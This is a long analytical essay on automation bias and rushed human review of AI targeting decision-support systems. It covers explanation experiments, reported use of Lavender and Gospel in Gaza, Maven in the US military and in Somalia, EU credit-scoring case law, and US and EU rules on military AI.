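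In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated the psychology behind this by asking 200 people whether cars were worth more than $15,000 and giving them AI advice that was right half the time. About half also saw which features of the car had driven the AI's estimate. Overall, participants who felt they understood the system switched from right answers to wrong ones more often. Feeling that they understood it was by itself associated with fewer such mistakes, but also with greater trust in the AI and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the result, and these more than cancelled the benefit.

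That finding has a weakness: participants reported their trust only after finishing the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated their trust highly to justify having done so. Showing explanations correlated only weakly with accepting wrong advice (0.105), which could be chance in a group of 200. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that explanations do harm by themselves, though it gives good reason to doubt that feeling informed protects people from wrong advice.

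The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

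Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping doctors catch errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the model 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning made these errors neither more persuasive nor easier to catch. Some of the gain probably came from the model itself, which was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't.

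A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they followed it 80.0 percent of the time. This casts some doubt on Klaudia Klonowska's suggestion that several options encourage commanders to reflect. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five may look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. But the model made different errors in each format, so the cases behind the 80 percent may also have been harder.

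An explanation may not describe what the model did. Barot cites work by Jin and colleagues on a model that often reached the right diagnosis while misreading the medical image. Suppose software labels a lorry a launcher and gives a raised frame at the back as the reason, when the output depended on the gravel. The analyst looks, finds something like a frame, and approves the label with more confidence than before. A useful explanation points her to evidence that would look different if the output were wrong.

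### Plans that no commander understands

Hill and Blair, a professor at the US Army War College and an officer at Army Cyber Command, assume that explanation will fail. They use the example of the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Ulysses Grant marched into enemy territory without secure supply lines. William Sherman thought the plan was reckless, but he trusted Grant and followed orders, and the plan worked. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look just as wrong to experienced officers. They cite a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal.

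In their view, the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and in wartime nobody will have time to verify an explanation of it. A commander must then act on advice he doesn't understand, or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who uses AI better. They propose that he rely instead on agreement between several separately developed AIs, much as artillery crews fire only when independently calculated solutions match. The AIs would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed on it. Disagreement would signal bad data or a hidden bias, and a person would then step in.

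Agreement between the systems would be weak evidence, though, if they had learned from the same wargames or used the same database. Three AIs that relied on the outdated entry for the Minab school could all have identified the school as a naval building.

The proposal also works against its own purpose, because other planners would probably not produce a plan as strange as Grant's. The comparison would therefore tend to hold back the plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use. The person called in to resolve the disagreement would then face Sherman's problem. A commander also can't fight a campaign again to correct a mistake, the way gunners can correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands. Cross-checking seems better suited to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher.

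### Judgement about the machine

Wood and Rebera rely more on the person, arguing that experienced people notice what matters in a situation in ways that no set of rules can capture. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but not register that he is bathing, a detail that could make an officer hesitate to kill him. People can apply the same sensitivity to the software, as a handler does to an animal. The handler can't explain what goes on in the animal's head, but learns from small cues what it is about to do and when it is near its limits.

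They argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. They write that judgement is a finite resource that fatigue and overload deplete, and that she should delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement. In their example, she can handle the present threat but not a second front as well, her subordinates are fully occupied, and her more predictable systems can't reduce the load enough. She should not deploy a system she doesn't understand at all, and her superiors should take the choice away from her if her judgement is poor.

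Someone who knows an opaque system's habits can doubt one output and trust the next, which is a good answer to the claim that an operator can only accept or ignore what it produces. A lung radiologist in Lebovitz and colleagues' fieldwork did this when he dismissed two marks as pieces of bone that sometimes look like nodules. But an animal handler works with the same animal for years and soon finds out whether it was right, whereas developers may replace a model within weeks, and a targeting officer may never learn what was in the building. Without that feedback, familiarity could make her more confident without improving her judgement.

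Their advice on how much to delegate is less convincing. To keep people from losing their skills, they say that anyone who has delegated a task should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, and that anyone with more left has delegated too much. A commander who followed this advice would have nothing in reserve if the second front opened that evening. An exhausted person may also misjudge how exhausted she is.

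Wood and Rebera offer no experiment, but Barot describes one relevant to their comparison with animal handlers. Mozannar and colleagues trained people to work with a question-answering model by showing them selected examples of its successes and failures, with feedback on each. The trained users became better at deciding when to rely on the model's answer. They learned something about how the model behaved without seeing how it reached its answers, but only because the feedback showed them when it was wrong.

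## How fast review turns advice into a decision

An analyst who has half an hour to review a lorry marked "launcher" can find a second image, see the hay on the back and reject the nomination. The label's influence on her is weak because her own evidence can settle the matter. If she has only twenty seconds, the label's influence is strong, and she will probably approve the nomination because she doesn't have time to find evidence against it.

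### Twelve minutes for each nomination

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 10 hours a day, for a total of 200 hours. If software sends them 1,000 nominations a day, they have an average of 12 minutes for each. If proper verification takes 30 minutes, they can verify only 400 a day. The other 600 must wait or go forward based only on the software's output.

The reviewers could instead spend 12 minutes on each of the 1,000 nominations, but that may be worse. If finding and comparing a second image takes 25 minutes, nobody does it, and every nomination gets the same incomplete check.

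A commander who allows no unverified strikes will also lose some real targets. The queue grows by 600 a day, and after a week it holds more than ten days' work. A barracks will still be there in ten days, but a launcher will have driven away.

Suppose he lets the 600 through. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the reviewers pick their 400 at random and catch every error among them, they reject 40. The commander then has 960 approved targets, of which 60 are wrong. All 960 have a person's approval, but there is no way to tell from the approval which 360 someone verified. To catch the other errors, the reviewers would need more colleagues, fewer nominations or quicker checks, and they usually control none of these.

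### Where the twenty seconds come from

The best-known allegation of rushed approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two of the tools involved. The Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the second tool, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war officers could adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

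Only one of the six officers gave the figure of 20 seconds per target. That officer said staff were often a "rubber stamp" and would normally take about 20 seconds, enough to make sure the person was male. The claim became more general as others repeated it. Later the same month, a follow-up in +972 Magazine, which had published the original investigation, attributed the figure to plural "intelligence officers". Fortune (2024) also wrote that officers in general spent only seconds, but added that it could not verify the unnamed sources. The Guardian's report does not independently confirm the figure because, according to The Washington Times (2024), it used the accounts the same six officers had given Abraham.

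The officers also put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. According to Abraham, army staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were marked by mistake. Reviewers who confirmed only that a target was male could catch a wrongly marked woman, but they would miss all the wrongly marked men.

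At 20 seconds per name, the 20 reviewers in the illustration could get through 37,000 names in roughly one day (about 206 hours of work in total). They would need about three months if they spent 30 minutes on each. The real number of reviewers may have been quite different, but no plausible team could have properly verified that many names within the first weeks of the war.

The usual figure for the Gospel, 100 targets a day, predates the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the system produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously, and that the military attacked half of the system's targets.

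Counts of actual strikes come from the military. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) cites the military's statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) gives a total of more than 22,000 by mid-December. Neither count separates targets that software proposed from those that people found, so we can't tell how many approvals followed a machine's output.

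### A database or a target list

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. In 2024 it responded that Lavender was "simply a database" and that analysts had to examine targets independently, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services. That is four times as many witnesses as in 2024, but the film is not a separate inquiry, because Abraham co-directed it and it also uses earlier reporting. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon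 (2026) reports that the military called the film riddled with factual errors and denied that it had let AI select targets, approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignored the results of its strikes.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares a tool of this kind to a specialised search engine and finds the two sides at least partly in agreement. On this reading, they differ mainly over what happened after the software produced its output. Whatever the officers or the military call it, the software is a database if analysts investigate every name it returns, and a target list if the names go to the people who plan strikes after a 20-second check. There could also have been a formal order to examine each target independently, which an officer under pressure satisfied in 20 seconds.

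As RUSI points out, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. If those systems recorded when an officer opened and approved each file, the records would show how long reviews took. The military has the best evidence on review times, and its denials would be more persuasive if it published some.

### An order to hurry

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it may not describe automation bias. +972 Magazine quotes Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, as saying that the problem was also how the army used these systems, and that "those are human decisions". The magazine's sources said that officials had loosened the criteria for whom the army could kill at home and raised the number of civilian deaths permitted in each strike. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, likewise describe the killing of civilians as calculated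 and intentional.

The demand for more targets also came from people. According to a Yedioth Ahronoth account retold by Ben Daniel, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi said the military had not approved that many. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. If officers later approved names in seconds, they may have done so to meet a demand for volume, not because they especially trusted the machine. The Conversation quotes an officer who said reviewing every target was "not feasible".

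An order to hurry and automation bias can also occur together. The reported approval allowed officers to skip the raw intelligence but did not forbid them to open it. An officer who had time and a reason for doubt, but still checked only the target's sex, would fit the definition of automation bias. An army could separate the two explanations by giving the same officers the same names and 30 minutes to review each one. If they began to open the files and reject people, haste had been the problem, but if they still stopped after 20 seconds, they were relying too much on the system. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

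Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders could not have killed on this scale without AI. His own anecdote only partly supports this. Halevi's answer suggests that a shortage of approved targets was holding the air force back, and software could end that shortage. But Netanyahu's reply suggests that he was willing to bomb without targets, in which case the destruction might have been similar, with less paperwork.

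### Twenty people in place of 2,000

American officials usually present speed as an achievement. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from a 2024 study by the authors' own institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Computers and communications also improved in other ways over those 19 years, and the comparison doesn't include how many mistakes each team made.

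Much of the saving probably came from clerical work. Drew Cukor estimated that people spent only about 3 percent of their time on analysis. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much as 60 people doing analysis full time. Twenty people would have only a third as much time for analysis, even if software assembled the data for them. So a tool that removes only clerical work can still leave less human thought for each target if the headquarters cuts more staff time than the tool saves.

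The corps also aimed to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Probasco's 2024 study, *Building the Tech Coalition*. For a team of 20, that is one decision every 72 seconds per person, which is enough time to read a summary but not to question it. This was an aim rather than a record of what the corps did, and many dismissals could be easy.

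Maven has since spread well beyond the corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying during the Iran war that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". In that statement, Cooper doesn't distinguish between searching for nearby aircraft, which can be cut to seconds with no loss of judgement, and searching for reasons not to strike, where the same speed might greatly weaken judgement.

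Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives US Central Command's figure of 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran campaign. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average.

A high strike rate does not by itself prove that review was rushed. Central Command had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, so officers could have examined many of the first 1,000 long before the war. The strike on the school in Minab shows that old entries also need a recent check, and reviewers have the least time for one on a day with 1,000 strikes. Targets found later in a campaign have not had years of review. The Arms Control Association writes that the system can read damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists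 within minutes. Reviewers have to keep up with the software unless headquarters adds more of them or lets nominations wait.

### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard witnesses on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that speeding up the process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

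Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a given environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions, as well as how autonomous it is. He said statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. That matters for a hurried reviewer, because a system that handled the last fifty lorries well may fail on one that looks almost the same to her.

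The witnesses described a risk, but Oliverio's report of the hearing includes no measurements of how long American reviewers take or how often they reject a nomination. The Pentagon could supply both figures for Maven if it records them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

If faster targeting leads to worse decisions, civilian deaths might rise after an army adopts it. Shabibi looked for such a rise in Somalia, in the same Airwars investigation that covered the vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound. Airwars collects reports of alleged American strikes and records the minimum number of civilians killed in each. Shabibi compared the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reportedly arrived at an airbase used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts.

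| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but a difference of that size could easily be chance when the groups are so small.

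Policy changes are an obvious alternative explanation for the larger number of strikes. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-level commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

The timing supports this explanation. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) described the escalation in November 2017, a month before Maven arrived. The Mail & Guardian reports Amnesty International's yearly counts as 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The counts rose by 21 in the year before Maven arrived and by 12 in the year after.

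Airwars could test the two explanations better by splitting its records at March and December 2017. If harm per strike jumped in March, the looser rules are more likely the cause. If it changed only after December, Maven would become a more plausible cause. But even that comparison would not show which strikes used the software. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated a 2024 American strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI.

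It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia relied on Maven at first. Bot Mutiny repeats a claim from Katrina Manson's book that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had gathered the first training footage there. If the models did perform that badly in Somalia, analysts who followed them would have made many errors, but analysts might equally have learned to ignore the models.

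Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence the AI reduced harm, is fair. Palantir told him that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians, but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures. The counts don't show that Maven increased harm either.

### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that speed could increase destruction even if reviewers checked every target perfectly. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy forces but do not oblige it to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and process more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. With that many available, a shortage of targets no longer limits the violence, and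 armies move closer to using all the force the law allows.

Suppose each strike kills one civilian on average and a lawyer correctly finds each one proportionate. An army that strikes 100 targets a year kills 100 civilians a year, while one that strikes 50 a day kills 18,250. Because each legal review covers only one attack, the lawyers can make no mistakes in either case. An operator can likewise be well informed about every strike he approves without limiting the total number of deaths.

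Greater accuracy might not prevent this. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, total deaths rise by half. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total at 25. Ben Daniel writes of Gaza that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". He goes further than Shereshevsky and Shany, because he thinks the approvals there only made the strikes look lawful.

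Shereshevsky and Shany suggest, among other remedies, stricter limits on strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only when the target had high value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to define "high value", and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

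He calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. That uncertainty is serious because armies flattened cities long before computers, and a government that wants destruction can order it without a list of targets. The argument seems strongest where an army insists on an identified target for each strike, because a shortage of targets would not hold it back otherwise.

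### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems can reply that speed gives reviewers more time to think. If software gathers the images, dates and reports on a building in a minute, the officer has more of her half hour to study them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict says AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, provided people remain accountable.

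In the illustration, suppose better software cuts proper verification of a nomination from 30 minutes to 10. The 20 reviewers can then verify 1,200 nominations a day. That is enough to cover all 1,000 and leave each reviewer about 100 minutes a day for the hardest cases.

But if the same software also raises the number of nominations to 3,000, they can still verify only 40 percent of them, and the number left unverified rises from 600 to 1,800.

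The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* gives a reason to expect the second outcome, arguing that developers optimise such systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, not to reduce civilian harm. Still, the same software could search for signs of a school as readily as for a launcher, and commanders, who decide how many nominations to accept in a day, could spend the saved minutes on checking. In the Yedioth account of the cabinet meeting, Halevi reported 1,500 strikes and the prime minister wanted 5,000.

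## When the law treats support as a decision

A reviewer who approves 600 nominations that nobody has verified has formally made 600 decisions, but a court might disagree. The clearest legal test of when a system's output is itself the decision comes from a civilian dispute over a German loan.

### A credit score that was already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal which facts it had used or how much each counted. It also said that it only supplied information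 and that its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

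Nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score by itself. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include the result of calculating a probability. To assess the score's effect, it relied on the German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision, even though a bank formally makes another one afterwards.

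The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't have one. SCHUFA had the explanation but wouldn't have to give it to her. After the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took its description of lending practice from the German judges. The legal result therefore depends on both how the machine produces the output and what the user does with it. If banks regularly lent to people with low scores, producing the same score might not count as a decision.

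In 2025 the Court added to this in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile-phone contract worth about 10 euros a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Under guidance that European data-protection regulators endorsed in 2018, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

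### Three targeting outputs under the same test

The GDPR does not govern armed conflict. It excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and it protects only personal data, which a photograph of a lorry may not contain. Its test is still useful for sorting the outputs of targeting software.

Suppose software labels 100 lorries as launchers. An analyst has a clear photograph of each and half an hour to study it, and she rejects 30 of the labels. The labels inform her, but they do not play a determining role, so the decision is hers.

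Suppose software gives each of 100 men a score for likely membership in an armed group. Reviewers check only that each one is male, and they approve 98. Under the Court's reasoning, producing the scores would already count as the decision. The same would apply to Lavender if the Israeli officers' account of it is accurate.

A ranked list is harder to classify. An analyst opens the first 50 of 1,000 vehicles, so in practice nobody examines a low-ranked vehicle. This resembles a low credit score, which nearly always led to a refusal. But the driver of a lorry ranked 600th has no reason to complain, because nobody attacks him. If his lorry is a launcher, the people harmed by the omission are those it later fires at, and the software may never have held any data about them. Article 22 protects the person whom the output describes, so it is poorly suited to harm caused by omissions.

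The phrase "in almost all cases" also has a weakness as a measure, because reviewers who approve 95 of 100 nominations may be approving blindly, or they may have checked each one and found 95 correct. A high approval rate is a good reason to suspect strong influence, but only the reversal and search tests could confirm it.

### Everyone who plans or decides

The law of armed conflict starts from people's duties, so it does not need to classify a machine's output as support or decision. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places a duty on anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty. However, according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), the rule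 is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

An officer who sets up the software that produces a target list could be one of those who "plan" a strike, even if she never approves it.

Wolf divides the use of such software into stages. Somebody first decides which class of people or objects the army may lawfully attack, then chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class and the features to sort them by. The software and its operator then do the sorting. If they don't know where a target is, they must also find and identify it. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because an error at any of them can kill a civilian. In his example, an army carefully and correctly judges a factory to be a military objective, but that work is useless if the pilots fly too high to tell the factory from similar civilian ones.

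In the reported use of Lavender, people decided that members of Hamas were lawful targets, and the software only estimated who was a member. It reportedly used features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Neither makes anyone a lawful target. Both are proxies for membership, as a uniform is, but a uniform is usually much more reliable.

Someone also has to choose how many of these features are enough. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows every feature has a 99 percent probability of being a target, but only half of the real targets show them all. Among 1,000 fighters, that setting would mark 500, along with about five civilians. Suppose a commander who wants to find more fighters accepts people who show 90 percent of the features, and the new setting marks 800 fighters and 200 civilians. That adds 300 fighters and about 195 civilians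 to the list. Wolf writes that a commander must quantify and balance such effects. No treaty sets the probability required, although Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

Wolf considers measuring the false positive rate the first possible precaution, because the value of the others depends on it. However, he uses the term in two senses, and confusing them could be disastrous. Suppose a million people live in an area, 30,000 of them fighters, and the software finds half of the fighters. If it also wrongly marks 1 percent of the civilians, the list includes 9,700 civilians, who make up 39 percent of it. If instead 1 percent of the people on the list are civilians, it includes only about 150. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 1 percent rate in either case.

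### What counts as feasible

Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and not merely possible, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a change to the software would halve its errors but slow it down. The change would remove 100 errors for an army with 200 wrong nominations in 1,000, but only five for an army with ten. The law might therefore require the change of the first army but not of the second.

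Under this reading, an army whose software nominates 1,000 targets a day could argue that checking each one for half an hour is infeasible, because 500 hours of review a day would slow its operations too much. But the army chose how many nominations to accept, and it can delay a strike unless the target is about to move.

Wolf also distinguishes two ways for an operator to catch a false positive. The operator can look at the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right, or she can apply features of her own that the software did not have. An analyst does the second when she notices hay that the software ignored.

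### Care, proportionality and the reasonable commander

Article 57 also requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians during their operations. This duty applies before any particular target is nominated, so it seems to cover keeping a target database up to date, as the strike in Minab suggests. Those in charge of an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

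Even a verified target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose two strikes would each kill four civilians, but one would stop a rocket crew about to fire on a town and the other would destroy a shed of spare tyres. Software that estimates civilian deaths would give the same figure for both, although the harm is plainly excessive only in the second.

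Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that such figures may reduce the assessment to a calculation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning it requires. She sees AI as continuing a trend that includes casualty models, blast-radius calculations and risk tables. Her argument seems strongest for limits such as the American casualty cut-off value, which a commander can mistake for permission. But a commander without an estimate has to guess, and may guess too low. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

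The Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić applied the reasonable commander standard by referring to a "reasonably well-informed person" in the position of the accused. When a commander relies on software, being well informed should include knowing how the software fails. A commander who never asked how often it errs about a given type of target may have acted unreasonably before he receives the first target nomination. A commander who asked and was given false figures is in a better legal position, though this does not make civilians any safer.

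Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of these systems, they argue that the systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law assigns to people. They attribute the danger to cognitive bias, system errors and speed. In a paper of her own, Dorsey adds that people often treat errors in such software as not critical because they assume a human will correct them.

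That presumption is indeed weak, given how operators behaved in the mammogram and radar experiments. The conclusion about Israel is less certain, because the military disputes much of what officers have said about its systems.

### The reply that the law binds the user

Defenders of decision support reply that the law already covers it, because the law binds whoever uses a tool and doesn't dictate which tool they use. Wolf notes that Israel and others want critics to consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual likewise assigns the duties in an attack to people, not weapons.

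This seems legally correct. A commander who attacks without verifying the target breaks the same rule whether it came from software, an informer or a mark on a map. There is also no legal reason to prefer the older methods. Wolf sees no inherent reason why an AI system should produce more false positives than people do, and if it produced fewer, the duty to take precautions might favour using it.

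But under this reply, armies may have to do more than its supporters intend. If the user carries the whole duty, she must be able to perform it with the system she has. A commander who can't find out the system's error rate, or has no time to check its output, may then have to refuse to use it. Otherwise there is a gap much like the one that worried the Court in the SCHUFA case. The officer who approves the strike can't explain the system's output, and the company that built the system says it only supplied the software.

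Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl make a similar argument on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. As Dorsey summarises it, they accept that software can provide valuable input to legally required decisions but say it should never replace human judgement. Human Rights Watch warned in 2024 that Israel's digital tools risked causing violations of the existing rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and taking precautions. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Blanchard and Bruun's comparison, has asked what policy on decision support could borrow from the older debate about autonomous weapons.

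### What the American directive covers

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

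Some decision support falls within the directive. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets to an operator, as long as the operator still selects which ones to engage. The directive could therefore cover a yellow box on a missile battery's own console, but it probably would not cover the same box on a headquarters map that is not connected to any particular weapon.

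CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that people still read the directive as applying to the drone or munition, although software increasingly chooses the targets. The paper proposes that any agent, including software, should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This would close only part of the gap, because Maven waits for a person's approval and so would still fall outside the definition, however little that person checked.

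On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm from such systems. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive.

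Members of Congress have tried to extend the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the directive cover mission planning, including systems that "support" or "recommend". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not generally cover such systems now. The Senate committee's version, as Liang describes it, would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of failures and near misses. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating over what to add to the bill on 3 December, so neither version seems to have become law.

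An earlier defence act, for 2026, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That could produce better estimates of the error rates of Maven's models, but testing a model doesn't measure what its users do with the answers.

### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem in law. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. With some exceptions, when certain systems identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

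Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. A product sold for both civilian and military use can still fall under it. So the law may require a supplier to design one version of its software to discourage automation bias, but allow it to omit those features from a version built only for targeting.

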